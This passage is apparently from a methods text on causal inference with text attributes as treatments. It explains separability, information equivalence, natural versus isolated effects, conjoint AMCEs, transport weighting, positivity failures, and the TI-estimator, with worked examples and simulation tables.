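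Fong and Grimmer use the example of a negative political advertisement, and they advise against adjusting for its tone. They argue that even if a campaign could deliver a negative advertisement in a positive tone, the tone is a consequence of the type of advertisement and therefore part of the treatment. Being a consequence of negativity and being part of it are different reasons not to adjust. If tone is only a consequence, someone could still ask what negativity does when the tone stays the same, but that question has no answer if a hostile tone is part of what makes an advertisement negative. Which reason applies depends on how the codebook defines negativity. At the start of their article, Fong and Grimmer define an advertisement as negative if it includes negative information about the opponent. "Congratulations to Senator Hill on her fortieth missed vote!" meets that definition in a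 cheerful tone, so negativity and tone are separable. If coders instead look for attacks that sound hostile, tone is part of the attribute, and it makes no sense to try to hold it fixed. Fong and Grimmer's advice is right in both cases for the overall effect of running negative advertisements.

### Social categories

Many text experiments change the sex or race of a candidate or job applicant, but it is controversial whether the person's other characteristics can stay the same. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2020 that causal models of sex discrimination often mistake constitution for causation. Such a model may have an arrow from sex to the choice of a university department, and it assumes that an analyst can intervene on one part of the diagram without disturbing the others. They think many of these supposed effects are *constitutive features* of sex, meaning that they are part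 of what it is to have that social status. If being a woman in a given society partly consists in facing certain roles and expectations, then a comparison that holds all of those fixed doesn't measure the effect of being a woman.

A supporter of Pearl's view could reply that sex is a cause because other things respond to it. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* gives hormone levels and height as examples. This is a good answer to people who say that nothing can be a cause unless someone can manipulate it. It is a weaker answer to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who object that some of the features in the diagram aren't responses to sex.

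In 2016, Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed treating race as a "bundle of sticks", a composite of elements such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood, and studying the elements that someone can change. This gives researchers definite treatments. But a defender of the constitutive view can answer that a dialect carries racial meaning only because of the other elements, so its effect on listeners cannot be separated out as one part of the effect of race.

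Another reply to this objection works especially well for texts. An experimenter who changes "She is a lawyer" to "He is a lawyer" has changed a pronoun but not anyone's sex. The pronoun's effect on readers is well defined regardless of what sex consists of, and it can be strong evidence of discrimination. The objection applies only if the experimenter calls the result "the effect of gender" and claims to have held everything else about the person constant.

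### The separability assumption

Imai and Nakamura turn the requirement that an attribute can change by itself into a formal assumption, *separability*. With Z = g(x) for the attribute and B = h(x) for the rest of the text, as before, it has two conditions besides the assumption that the response depends only on Z and B:

1. Z is not a function of B. There is no f such that g(x) = f(h(x)), even for some of the texts.
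2. B is not a function of Z. There are no functions k and r such that h(x) = k(g(x), r(x)) for every text, where switching the first input of k from 0 to 1 would change B for at least one text.

Taken literally, these conditions are too strong, because it is always possible to construct functions that violate them. For condition 1, an f that always returns 1 matches g for every text that has the attribute. For condition 2, r(x) could be the whole text, and k could return the true B when its first input matches that text and a wrong B when it doesn't. Imai and Nakamura's proofs and examples show they mean that no value of B may determine whether the text has the attribute, and that an editor must be able to change the attribute without changing B. They say that researchers need to be able to imagine biographies with and without a military background while the other relevant features stay constant.

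Condition 1 implies positivity. If some value b occurred only in texts with the attribute, then knowing b would settle Z, which the condition forbids. So

0 < Pr(Z = 1 | B = b) < 1 for every b.

Separability means that the *support* of Z and B, the set of combinations that can occur, includes every value of Z with every value of B. Estimated propensity scores close to 0 or 1 are therefore a sign that separability may have failed.

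Imai and Nakamura give an example of a separable pair. The attribute is whether a sentence has a male pronoun, and B is whether it mentions a lawyer or a doctor. Two of the three sentences about lawyers and doctors have a male pronoun, but only one of the other three does, so the features are correlated. Yet an editor can swap "he" and "she" in every sentence without changing the profession.

In their inseparable pair, the attribute is the title "Mr." and B records whether the sentence has a male pronoun:

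| Sentence | "Mr." | Male pronoun | After switching the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs. Park loves her children. | no | no | Mr. Park loves his children. |
| Mr. Lee met with the team. | yes | no | Mrs. Lee met with the team. |
| Mr. Zhou said he would pay. | yes | yes | Mrs. Zhou said she would pay. |
| Mrs. Li met him. | no | yes | Mr. Li met him. |

All four combinations of title and pronoun occur, so a check for full support would pass. But changing "Mrs. Park" to "Mr. Park" also requires changing "her" to "his" if the children are still to belong to the same parent. Full support is therefore necessary for separability but not sufficient. Separability also depends on which edits we allow. "Mr. Park loves the children" has the new title and no male pronoun, but it doesn't specify whose children they are.

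Separability allows any amount of correlation, so humility and vividness satisfy it. It excludes attributes tied by meaning or composition if the tie prevents one from changing while the other stays the same, as with a hostile tone and an attribute whose codebook requires one. For attributes linked by habit, such as optimism and positive emotion, separability depends on the intervention. Imai and Nakamura take condition 2 to imply that intervening on Z leaves the distribution of B unchanged. That holds if an editor changes the predictions in a text and leaves the emotional words alone. It fails if a writer is told to sound optimistic, because the writer will probably also use more cheerful words.

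In simulations, Imai and Nakamura found that their estimator can fail when the attribute and a confounder share words. They first used separable features, with keywords for military service as the attribute and a topic and the biography's sentiment as confounders. Under weak confounding, the estimator's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in 94% of runs. They then used two topics that shared words such as "college", "elected" and "senator", one as the attribute and the other as the confounder. The intervals contained the true effect in none of the 200 runs.

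Statistical checks can detect some failures of positivity, but they can't show that an attribute can be changed without changing the rest of the text. To test this, Imai and Nakamura suggest asking a person or a language model to alter only the attribute, collecting new responses to the altered texts, and comparing the estimated effect with the original one. A mismatch may mean that the attribute isn't separable, or that the editor changed something else by mistake.

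### What readers infer from a clean edit

Even an edit that leaves every other word in place can change what readers believe about things the text doesn't mention. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey, 2018) describes this problem. One of its experiments extends an earlier study of the democratic peace, the idea that democracies rarely fight each other. Such studies ask people whether they would support an attack on an unnamed country, described either as a democracy or as not a democracy. The label also changed where readers thought the country was. Two versions of a text have *information equivalence* if their readers hold the same beliefs about such background facts.

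An invented example shows how large the problem can be. Suppose 41% of people who read about the non-democracy support attacking it, compared with 29% of people who read about the democracy, a difference of 12 points. The text doesn't mention alliances, but 20% of the first group and 50% of the second assume the country is an ally. If this belief lowers support by 20 points for both types of government, the 30-point gap in belief accounts for 6 of the 12 points, and only the other 6 can come from democracy itself.

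Aliasing is a different problem, in which another feature of the wording changes along with the attribute. In the present case, only the label changes in the text, and the other change is in readers' beliefs. Fong and Grimmer describe aliasing as distinct and prior, since it would remain even if readers drew no inferences. A researcher could also eliminate aliasing, and readers might still guess at alliances.

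Whether the guesses cause bias depends on the estimand. Y(Z, B) is a reader's whole response to the text, including any guesses the reader makes. A campaign deciding whether to mention a candidate's military service wants those guesses counted, because its voters will make them too. A political scientist who wants to know whether democracy itself makes people less willing to attack a country wants to exclude them. She uses the label as an instrument for a belief about the type of government, but the label also affects support for an attack through beliefs about alliances, so the exclusion restriction from the previous section fails.

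Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey recommend using *placebo tests* to detect the problem. These tests ask readers about background facts that ought to be the same in both versions. If the answers differ, the versions aren't information equivalent. Among the remedies they tried, encouraging readers in general terms to treat the background as equal didn't work. Stating background facts in both versions, for example that the country is not an ally, evened out beliefs about those facts and closely related ones, but not about others.

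The remaining remedy was to build a chance event into the story, such as a coup that succeeds in one version and fails in the other, so that readers can infer little about the country's past from its type of government. This *embedded natural experiment* can make all of readers' background beliefs the same across versions. Fong and Grimmer object that texts often leave no room for a chance event. When they do, the experiment measures the attribute's effect in an unusual story, and researchers must assume that the effect is the same in ordinary ones.

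## What is held fixed: several effects from one table

Even if an attribute can change while the rest of the text stays the same, "the effect of the attribute" may refer to several different numbers, depending on whether researchers hold the rest fixed and how they weight the average. Fong and Grimmer give an invented example small enough to work through by hand.

The texts are campaign advertisements. Z is 1 if an ad is negative, and B is 1 if it focuses on policy positions. The example assumes that no other feature of an ad affects turnout and that ads reach viewers at random.

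| Advertisement | Share of all ads | Turnout among viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Not negative, no policy focus (Z = 0, B = 0) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Not negative, policy focus (Z = 0, B = 1) | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Negative, no policy focus (Z = 1, B = 0) | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Negative, policy focus (Z = 1, B = 1) | 0.10 | 0.39 |

Let μ(z, b) be the average turnout E[Y(z, b)], and let τ(b) = μ(1, b) − μ(0, b) be the effect of negativity at a given b. Negativity lowers turnout by 5 points in ads without a policy focus, so τ(0) = −0.05, and by 11 points in ads with one, so τ(1) = −0.11. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) targets *conditional* effects like these, where the conditioning variables include a text's length, content and style. Most researchers want a single figure, though, and there are several ways to get one.

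### The natural effect

The simplest figure is the difference between average turnout after negative ads and after all other ads. A quarter of the negative ads focus on policy (0.10 out of 0.40), compared with two thirds of the others (0.40 out of 0.60), so

after negative ads: 0.75 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.39 = 0.360

after other ads: 1/3 × 0.40 + 2/3 × 0.50 = 0.467

difference: −0.107

This is the natural effect. In general,

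natural effect = sum over b of μ(1, b) × Pr(B = b | Z = 1) − sum over b of μ(0, b) × Pr(B = b | Z = 0).

Each group of ads keeps its own mix of policy and other content. Policy-focused ads are associated with higher turnout, and negative ads rarely focus on policy, so part of the 10.7 points reflects policy focus rather than attacks.

### The isolated effects

An isolated effect uses the same mix for both groups. Lin and colleagues call this mix the *target distribution*, P*, and define

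isolated effect = sum over b of τ(b) × P*(b).

P* can be any distribution over the rest of the text. In the example, P* is determined by the share p of ads with a policy focus, and the effect is −0.05 − 0.06p. Four choices of P* are common.

Using the whole collection means setting P*(b) = Pr(B = b). Half of all the ads focus on policy, so the effect is 0.5 × (−0.05) + 0.5 × (−0.11) = −0.080. This is the average effect as Fong and Grimmer define it.

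The *treated-only* effect uses the mix of B found in texts that have the attribute, so P*(b) = Pr(B = b | Z = 1). Its value is 0.75 × (−0.05) + 0.25 × (−0.11) = −0.065. It is smaller in magnitude because most negative ads have no policy focus, and negativity has a weaker effect in those ads.

The *untreated-only* effect uses the distribution of B among texts that lack the attribute, P*(b) = Pr(B = b | Z = 0), which gives 1/3 × (−0.05) + 2/3 × (−0.11) = −0.090. Because 40% of the ads are negative and 60% aren't, the weighted average of the two effects is 0.4 × (−0.065) + 0.6 × (−0.090), which is −0.080 again.

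The *overlap-weighted* effect gives more weight to values of B at which texts with and without the attribute are both common. With e(b) for the propensity score Pr(Z = 1 | B = b), the weight is proportional to Pr(B = b) × e(b) × (1 − e(b)). Here e(0) = 0.30/0.50 = 0.6 and e(1) = 0.10/0.50 = 0.2, so the weights are

no policy focus: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12

policy focus: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08

or 60% and 40% after rescaling. The effect is 0.6 × (−0.05) + 0.4 × (−0.11) = −0.074. An ordinary linear regression of turnout on negativity and policy focus, with no interaction term, gives the same number, so many researchers report an overlap-weighted effect without having chosen one.

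### Splitting the natural effect

Imagine cutting the attacks out of the negative ads and leaving their policy content as it was. Turnout among their viewers would be 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.425. The attacks therefore account for the drop from 0.425 to 0.360, which is the treated-only effect of −0.065. The remaining gap, from 0.467 to 0.425, separates two groups of ads without any attacks, so it can only come from their different mixes of policy content:

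−0.065 + (−0.042) = −0.107.

The split of the natural effect depends on which group of ads one starts from. Adding attacks to the non-negative ads would lower turnout from 0.467 to 0.377. This is the untreated-only effect of −0.090, and it leaves −0.017 for the difference in mix. The two splits differ because attacks lower turnout more in policy-focused ads, so the share of the natural effect due to negativity has no single correct value.

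In two other versions of the example, the natural effect and all four isolated effects are equal. In one, the same share of negative ads and other ads (60%) focus on policy, and every effect is −0.086. In the other, policy focus doesn't affect turnout, and every effect is −0.05. These cases meet Fong and Grimmer's condition for trusting a plain comparison of means, which is that the rest of the text must be either independent of the attribute or irrelevant to the outcome. If attacks lowered turnout by the same amount in every ad, the isolated effects would equal each other, but the natural effect could still differ from them.

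### Which question each number answers

Suppose a broadcaster is worried about turnout, which is 42.4% across all viewers in the example. It could require campaigns to cut the attacks from their ads and keep everything else. Turnout among the 40% of viewers who now see negative ads would then rise by 6.5 points, which would raise overall turnout by 2.6 points, to 45.0%. Or it could reject negative ads and fill the slots with more of the non-negative ads already on air. Turnout among the same viewers would then rise by 10.7 points, and overall turnout by 4.3 points, to 46.7%. The treated-only effect applies to editing the ads, and the natural effect applies to replacing them. Replacement raises turnout more because it also gives viewers more policy content.

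The untreated-only effect is for someone who expects campaigns that now avoid attacks to start adding them to their ads. Turnout among those ads' viewers would fall by 9 points. The whole-collection effect compares a world in which every ad contains an attack with a world in which none does. It is a reasonable summary for a researcher who wants to know how much attacks matter in general, though nobody is likely to have to choose between those two worlds.

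The overlap-weighted effect is harder to connect to a decision, since nobody runs a campaign in which 40% of ads focus on policy because that is where the data are good. But it relies least on comparisons in which one side has few texts, so its confidence interval is usually narrower. It suits a researcher who mainly wants to know whether the attribute has any effect.

The treated-only effect also has weaker data requirements than the whole-collection effect. Every kind of negative ad needs a non-negative counterpart, but a kind of ad that is never negative has no weight, so it needs no negative counterpart. For this reason, Lin and colleagues prefer the treated-only effect when some kinds of text almost always or almost never have the attribute.

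### Whether the natural effect is biased

Fong and Grimmer regard −0.107 as a biased estimate of the effect of negativity. In their view, the true effect is −0.08, and policy focus confounds the comparison even though viewers got their ads at random.

The best argument for this view is that the natural effect can change when the ads change, even if viewers respond to each kind of ad exactly as before. Suppose that almost no negative ads focused on policy and almost all other ads did. The natural effect would be close to 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15. With the pattern reversed, it would be close to 0.39 − 0.40 = −0.01. In both cases, adding an attack to an ad would still lower the outcome by between 5 and 11 points. The natural effect can therefore fall well outside that range simply because campaigns make different ads, which makes it a poor measure for a theory about how voters react to attacks.

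Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023) nevertheless choose the natural effect in *TEXT-TRANSPORT*. They argue that the effect of optimism may be hard to interpret without the positive emotion that nearly always comes with it, so they study the effect of the two together.

Since optimism can occur without positive emotion, its isolated effect is well defined, but that effect may depend heavily on odd texts. Suppose only 1% of optimistic texts lack positive emotion, while 60% of the whole collection does. The whole-collection effect then gives 60% of its weight to a comparison in which that 1% makes up the entire optimistic side. If those few texts are stilted or sarcastic, they will dominate the result. The natural effect gives them only their actual share, 1%, of the average for optimistic texts.

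The natural effect is also much easier to estimate. The codebook function has to find the attribute, but researchers don't have to describe or measure the rest of the text. Estimating an isolated effect requires a stand-in for everything else that matters, and if the stand-in leaves out something important, the estimate can be wrong.

In their later paper on isolated effects, Lin and colleagues give a good reason for the extra work. Machine-generated texts with factual errors may also contain inflammatory language. If such texts mislead or upset readers, a developer can't tell from the natural effect whether to correct the errors, tone down the language, or do both. With the isolated effect of the errors, the developer can at least tell whether to correct them. Isolated effects are also the usual target elsewhere in the literature, including Gui and Veitch's controlled direct effect and Neubrander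 and colleagues' effect of the attribute alone.

The two sides disagree more about what to call the effect than about the statistics. In a randomised study, −0.107 is an unbiased estimate of the effect of showing someone a typical negative ad instead of a typical ad of any other kind, but a biased estimate of the effect of adding an attack to an ad. *TEXT-TRANSPORT* defines the natural effect as the causal effect "of an attribute", which encourages the second reading. A phrase like "the effect of seeing a negative ad instead of another ad" would be safer.

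The natural effect may also be the wrong number for advising writers. If a party tells a policy-minded candidate to go negative, she may attack her opponent's tax plan and keep her policy focus, in which case she loses 11 points. The instruction has the natural effect only if writers who get it produce ads like the existing negative ones and writers who don't get it produce ads like the existing non-negative ones. That is plausible when the attribute brings the other features with it, as optimism often does, but not when the correlation arises because different groups of people write the two kinds of text.

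Choosing a suitable P* can answer much of the objection about odd texts. The treated-only effect of optimism takes its weights from the optimistic texts, so only 1% of the weight goes to texts without positive emotion. The other 99% goes to comparing optimistic and non-optimistic texts that both have positive emotion. Non-optimistic texts with positive emotion may be rare, but readers wouldn't find them strange. For someone deciding whether to remove the optimism from a text and keep the positive emotion, the treated-only effect is more useful than the natural effect or the whole-collection effect.

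### The average marginal component effect

Survey researchers have argued about P* for years under another name. In a *conjoint experiment*, respondents choose between profiles, such as two candidates for office, and a computer draws each profile's attributes at random. In one experiment, 311 people each saw six pairs of presidential candidates who differed in religion, education, profession, income, race, age, military service and gender. These attributes have too many combinations for it to be practical to compare complete profiles with each other, and whole texts present much the same problem.

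In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto proposed estimating the *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE, instead. Respondents may choose a rich candidate with a different probability than a poor but otherwise identical candidate facing the same opponent. The AMCE of being rich is the average of this difference, rich minus poor, over every combination of other attributes and opponent, weighted by how often each combination occurs. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) still uses this definition.

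The AMCE is therefore an isolated effect whose P* is the distribution of all the other attributes. When the computer draws every attribute independently, rich and poor candidates have the same mix of other attributes on average. The plain difference in means then equals the AMCE, and the natural and isolated effects are the same.

Egami and colleagues carry the idea over to texts with several coded attributes. For attribute k, with Z₋ₖ for all the other coded attributes,

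AMCE of k = sum over Z₋ₖ of E[Y(Zₖ = 1, Z₋ₖ) − Y(Zₖ = 0, Z₋ₖ)] × m(Z₋ₖ),

where the analyst chooses the weights m. Their version assumes that the coded attributes capture everything in the text that matters to the response on average. Fong and Grimmer drop that assumption and also average over the uncoded rest of the text, B. The analyst still chooses the weights for the coded attributes, but the weights for B have to come from the collection of texts, because nobody can reweight features that nobody has measured.

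Researchers can choose weights that differ from the ones in their experiment, provided the experiment included every combination that gets a positive weight. Most don't use this freedom. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, by de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, reviewed political science articles from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% gave every value of every attribute the same probability. Fewer than 4% of conjoint studies gave a theoretical reason for their choice in the main text. Hainmueller and colleagues had suggested equal probabilities as the default, unless researchers had a strong substantive reason to do otherwise.

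The default can change a study's conclusion. Ono and Burden (2019) asked 1,583 people to choose between pairs of invented candidates. For candidates for Congress, being a woman changed the probability of winning a respondent's vote by −0.09 percentage points (confidence interval −1.71 to 1.48), so they found little sign of discrimination in those races. But two thirds of the invented Republicans were neutral on abortion or in favour of abortion rights, compared with only three of the 296 real Republican legislators whom de la Cuesta and colleagues looked up. When de la Cuesta and colleagues reweighted the same responses to match the characteristics of actual members of Congress, being a woman hurt Republican candidates and helped Democratic ones.

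For presidential candidates, the choice of weights made little difference. De la Cuesta and colleagues explain this by showing that the gap between two AMCEs depends on how much the attribute's effect varies with the other attributes, multiplied by how far apart the two distributions are. In the advertising example, the gap between two isolated effects is −0.06 times the difference in p. For presidential candidates, the effect of gender hardly varied with the other attributes, so even a large difference between the distributions changed the AMCE only slightly.

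Realistic weights aren't always the best ones, because some theories are about situations that seldom occur, such as tax plans that no government would propose, and testing them requires profiles that don't resemble real cases. But some combinations of attributes are so unrealistic that a respondent could hardly evaluate them, such as a research scientist with no formal education. Hainmueller and colleagues call comparisons involving these combinations "empty counterfactuals". In their experiment on immigration, they gave every immigrant in a highly skilled occupation at least two years of college. They defined the AMCE as an average over only those combinations of the other attributes that can occur with both of the values being compared.

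A researcher could apply the same exclusion to texts by leaving out combinations of optimism and gloom that no reader would take seriously. The estimate would then not cover such texts, which seems a small loss.

### Carrying a natural effect to another collection

A natural effect depends on the collection's mix of texts that have the attribute and on its mix of texts that don't. Researchers often have responses for one collection and want the effect in another. *TEXT-TRANSPORT* is a method for this problem.

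Take a second set of ads in which the shares, in the order of the first table, are 0.30, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.30. Nobody has measured how people respond to these ads, but if they respond to each kind as before, the old responses are enough. The method gives each old text a weight equal to its probability in the new collection divided by its probability in the old one:

| Advertisement | Old share | New share | Weight |
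|---|---|---|---|
| Not negative, no policy focus | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| Not negative, policy focus | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Negative, no policy focus | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Negative, policy focus | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 |

After weighting, 75% of the negative ads and 50% of the others focus on policy. Turnout is 0.25 × 0.35 + 0.75 × 0.39 = 0.38 after negative ads and 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.45 after the others. The natural effect is −0.07 in the new collection, compared with −0.107 in the old one. The whole-collection isolated effect changes much less, from −0.080 to −0.086.

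Real texts don't come in four kinds with known shares, so Lin and colleagues estimate the weights in two ways. The first uses a classifier that predicts which collection a text came from. If the two collections are the same size and the classifier gives an old text an 80% chance of being from the new collection, its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The second prompts a language model, GPT-3 in their experiments, to write like one collection and then like the other, and compares the probabilities it assigns to the text under each prompt.

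They tested both on three pairs of collections whose average responses they knew. The first pair consisted of Amazon reviews of musical instruments and of office supplies, with simulated votes on how helpful each review was. The second pair came from a set of sentences that people had rated for how positive they seemed. Sentences that their writers meant to be positive were more common in the source, and those meant to be negative were more common in the target. The third pair consisted of comments from the social media sites Reddit and Gab that crowdworkers had marked as hateful or not hateful. As a baseline, Lin and colleagues trained a model on the source responses and averaged its predictions for the target texts. The errors below are in standard deviations of the target response.

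| Method | Amazon | Rated sentences | Reddit to Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.073 | 0.903 | 0.351 |
| Weights from a classifier | 0.019 | 0.832 | 0.257 |
| Weights from a language model | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.943 |

The classifier beat the baseline every time, but its task on Amazon was easy because it used the true probabilities. On the rated sentences, it moved the estimate in the right direction but still missed the target by a statistically significant margin. The language model did far better on those sentences but far worse on the comments from Gab. Its average there was very close to the truth, but its confidence interval was very wide because the method divides one tiny probability by another, so small errors in either can produce huge weights.

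These tests are about average responses. The evidence about effects comes from comparing five word categories in the Reddit and Gab comments. On Reddit, internet slang, words that express insight and words about family had no significant effect on whether readers saw a comment as hateful. In the estimates transported to Gab, all three made a comment seem significantly less hateful. Function words such as pronouns and articles went from having no significant effect to making a comment seem more hateful. Profanity also seemed to have a larger effect on Gab, but that change wasn't significant. Lin and colleagues also estimated the effects directly from the Gab comments, and the results agreed with the transported estimates.

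This is good evidence that a natural effect from one site can mislead people who run another, but weaker evidence about the effects of the words themselves. Lin and colleagues conclude that using slang or mentioning family causes readers to see a Gab comment as less hateful. But the estimates are natural effects, and on a site with a lot of hate speech, comments that mention family may be about milder subjects. Adding a mention of family to a hateful comment might not change how hateful it seems. For profanity, they suggest that the swearing on Gab is harsher, which would mean the two sites have different versions of the attribute.

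The method also has two requirements that a user can check only in part. Responses in the source have to come from a randomised experiment or something as good, and any text that could occur in the target must have some chance of occurring in the source. Lin and colleagues don't expect to carry an effect from technical manuals to Shakespeare's poetry, for example. Even when the second requirement is met, an estimate can rest on few texts. In the second set of ads, three quarters of the weighted average for negative ads comes from a kind of ad that made up only a tenth of the original collection, so a study of 1,000 ads would base most of that figure on about 100 of them. The weights also adjust only for differences in the texts, so they can't show whether the people who see the new ads react differently from the people in the original study.

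## Positivity when the text determines the treatment

To estimate an isolated effect, a researcher compares texts that share the same B and differ in Z. In the campaign advertisements, B was a single yes-or-no feature. In real texts nobody knows exactly what B contains, so a cautious researcher might adjust for the entire text, which leaves nothing out. For polite complaints, that would mean calculating

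average over x of { E[Y | Z = 1, X = x] − E[Y | Z = 0, X = x] },

where X is the full text. No confounder in the wording can escape this adjustment. But consider the complaint "Please refund the second payment". Its wording makes it polite, so no impolite complaint has the same text, and there is nothing to put in the second average. Its propensity score, Pr(Z = 1 | X = x), is 1. Every other complaint has a score of 0 or 1 too, because the codebook function works out Z from the text alone. The adjustment removes all the confounding in the text, but it also removes every comparison.

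### Why a propensity score can be 0 or 1

In a real failure of positivity, no text could have the same content without the attribute. For example, a message that only apologises for troubling the bank has no impolite counterpart. The effect of politeness is undefined for such a message, so more data can't help. Separability rules this case out, and Fong and Grimmer exclude it by assuming that every value of B occurs both with and without the attribute. Because their condition applies to B, it can hold even though each exact text either has the attribute or lacks it.

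When the adjustment variables include the attribute itself, the positivity failure is only apparent. "Please refund the second payment" has an obvious impolite counterpart, "Refund the second payment". The polite request has a propensity score of 1 only because the researcher adjusted for the word "please", so the solution is to adjust for less of the text.

An estimated score can also be 0 or 1 because the sample is too small. If 2% of complaints about a rare product are polite, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no polite ones. In a sample of 500, that chance is practically zero. Adjusting for many features makes the problem much worse. Twenty yes-or-no features have over a million combinations, so most of 10,000 complaints may each have a unique combination, which makes their estimated scores exactly 0 or 1.

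Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, simulate this problem for studies where the text supplies the confounders but not the treatment, as when doctors' notes help to explain who received intravenous fluids. The treatment in their simulation depends on one hidden confounder, and positivity holds by construction. They then estimate propensity scores from many sparse features that stand in for the confounder. The estimated scores pile up near 0 and 1, and the share below 0.03 or above 0.97 grows as they add features. None of these features defines the treatment, so the extreme scores reflect scarcity rather than apparent failure. To reduce the problem, they select a small set of words that still captures the confounding.

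Fong and Grimmer raise the paradox as an objection to Pryzant and colleagues, to whom they attribute the formula at the start of this section. They point out that nobody can use the same text to adjust for differences both when the attribute is present and when it is absent. They are right about the formula, but the theorem in the published version of Pryzant and colleagues' paper adjusts for f(X), a function of the text that captures what readers respond to apart from the attribute. The theorem assumes positivity given f(X). Fong and Grimmer's own h has the same role as f, so both sides assume positivity given the same thing. The objection has more force against the estimation, because Pryzant and colleagues have to learn f from the data, and nothing in their estimator, TextCause, prevents the learned version from including politeness.

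### Adjusting for two predicted outcomes

Gui and Veitch try to discard just enough of the text. They divide it into a part that depends only on the attribute, a part that depends only on the writer's other choices, and a part that depends on both. In a polite complaint about a mortgage, "please" belongs to the first part and the loan number belongs to the second. "The misunderstanding about my late fee" belongs to the third, because a rude customer with the same problem might have written "your late-fee scam". They drop the first part and treat the other two as B.

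Their estimand, the controlled direct effect, is

average over b, among texts with the attribute, of { E[Y | b, Z set to 1] − E[Y | b, Z set to 0] }.

This is a treated-only isolated effect. It includes the effect of "please" but not the effect of writing "misunderstanding" instead of "scam", which belongs to B. The estimand will seem too narrow to anyone who thinks politeness consists mostly of such word choices. Positivity also actually fails if only polite customers ever write "misunderstanding", because their politeness can then be inferred from B. Gui and Veitch therefore have to assume that both polite and impolite complaints are possible at every value of B.

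Nobody can point to these parts in an actual text, but Gui and Veitch prove that a researcher doesn't need to. For each text x, let Q(1, x) be the expected outcome with the attribute and Q(0, x) the expected outcome without it, with B as it is in x. It is enough to adjust for these two numbers. An invented example with 300 complaints shows why:

| Complaint | Polite | Impolite | Timely reply if polite | Timely reply if impolite |
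|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage, dates given | 20 | 80 | 60% | 50% |
| Bank account, no dates | 60 | 40 | 60% | 50% |
| Bank account, dates given | 80 | 20 | 85% | 80% |

Without adjustment, polite complaints get a timely reply 18 points more often than impolite ones (72.5% against 54.3%). The top two rows describe different complaints, but the method groups them because they have the same pair of expected outcomes. In that group, 60% of polite complaints and 50% of impolite ones get a timely reply. The mix of mortgages and bank accounts doesn't affect these rates, so it can't bias the comparison, and the 10-point difference is correct. The difference in the bottom row is 5 points. Half of the 160 polite complaints are in each group, so the controlled direct effect is the average of the two differences, 7.5 points.

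Positivity still holds too. The pair depends on the text only through B, so a group's propensity score is an average of the scores of the kinds of text in it. If those scores are all strictly between 0 and 1, so is their average. For example, the top two rows have scores of 0.2 and 0.6 and equal numbers of complaints, so their group has a score of 0.4.

The theorem also requires that the text contains every common cause of attribute and outcome, and that readers perceive what writers intended.

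This construction only partly answers Fong and Grimmer's objection. Gui and Veitch define Q(0, x) as the expected outcome given the text x and the absence of the attribute. For a polite text, that combination is again impossible. Q(0, x) has a value there only if the outcome is assumed to depend on Z and B alone, so that the researcher can use the expected outcome for impolite texts with the same B. If the split exists, the estimand is well defined.

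In practice, though, a neural network has to do the borrowing. One part of the network learns from the polite complaints and another from the impolite ones. The second part must then predict replies for polite texts, even though it never trained on any. Two networks could fit every recorded reply equally well and still disagree about these predictions, and we couldn't tell from the recorded replies which network is right.

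### The estimator and its tests

Gui and Veitch call their method the TI-estimator, for "treatment ignorant". They train DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict the outcome with the attribute and without it, and also to predict the attribute itself. The estimator doesn't use this third prediction, but training on it makes the network less likely to discard information about confounders. To avoid testing a network on its own training data, they split the texts into five parts and take the predictions for each part from networks trained on the other four.

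They next estimate g(x), the probability of the attribute given the two predicted outcomes. This is much easier than estimating it from a whole text, because there are only two variables. The last step combines everything, with n₁ for the number of texts that have the attribute:

estimate = (1/n₁) × { sum over texts with the attribute of [Y − Q(0, x)]

− sum over texts without it of [g(x) / (1 − g(x))] × [Y − Q(0, x)] }.

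Suppose 60% of polite complaints get a timely reply and the network predicts that 47% would have gotten one if they had been impolite, a difference of 13 points. The second sum compares the network's predictions with actual replies to the impolite complaints, weighted to resemble the polite ones. If the actual reply rate is 3 points higher than predicted, the network's prediction was too low, and the estimate falls to 10 points.

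This correction makes the result much less sensitive to a poor network, because the remaining error depends on the product of the errors in Q and g, which is small when both are moderate. If a researcher just averages Q(1, x) − Q(0, x), the usual confidence interval is valid only if the network's error shrinks faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of texts. With the correction, the error only has to shrink faster than 1/n^(1/4). For 10,000 texts, 1/√n is 0.01 and 1/n^(1/4) is 0.1.

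Gui and Veitch tested the estimator on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music. The attribute was whether a review was positive (five stars) or negative (one or two stars). They simulated an outcome that depended on this attribute and on whether the product was a CD. They made 60% of CD reviews and 80% of the others positive, so product type was a confounder. The table gives the average bias over 100 simulations when the true effect was 1, and how often the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect.

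| Noise | Confounding | Bias, no adjustment | Bias, predictions only | Bias, TI-estimator | Coverage, predictions only | Coverage, TI-estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 1.071 | 0.100 | 0.069 | 0% | 57% |
| Low | High | 2.143 | 0.376 | 0.059 | 0% | 84% |
| High | Low | 1.068 | 0.563 | 0.088 | 0% | 87% |
| High | High | 2.140 | 0.548 | 0.049 | 0% | 80% |

The results were similar when the true effect was zero, although in one of those four settings the corrected estimate was more biased than the one from predictions alone (0.114 against 0.076). The correction helps a lot, but the intervals are still too narrow. Gui and Veitch attribute this to inaccuracy in the network's predictions. In the two settings they examined more closely, coverage rose to nearly 95% among the 50 simulations with the most accurate predictions.

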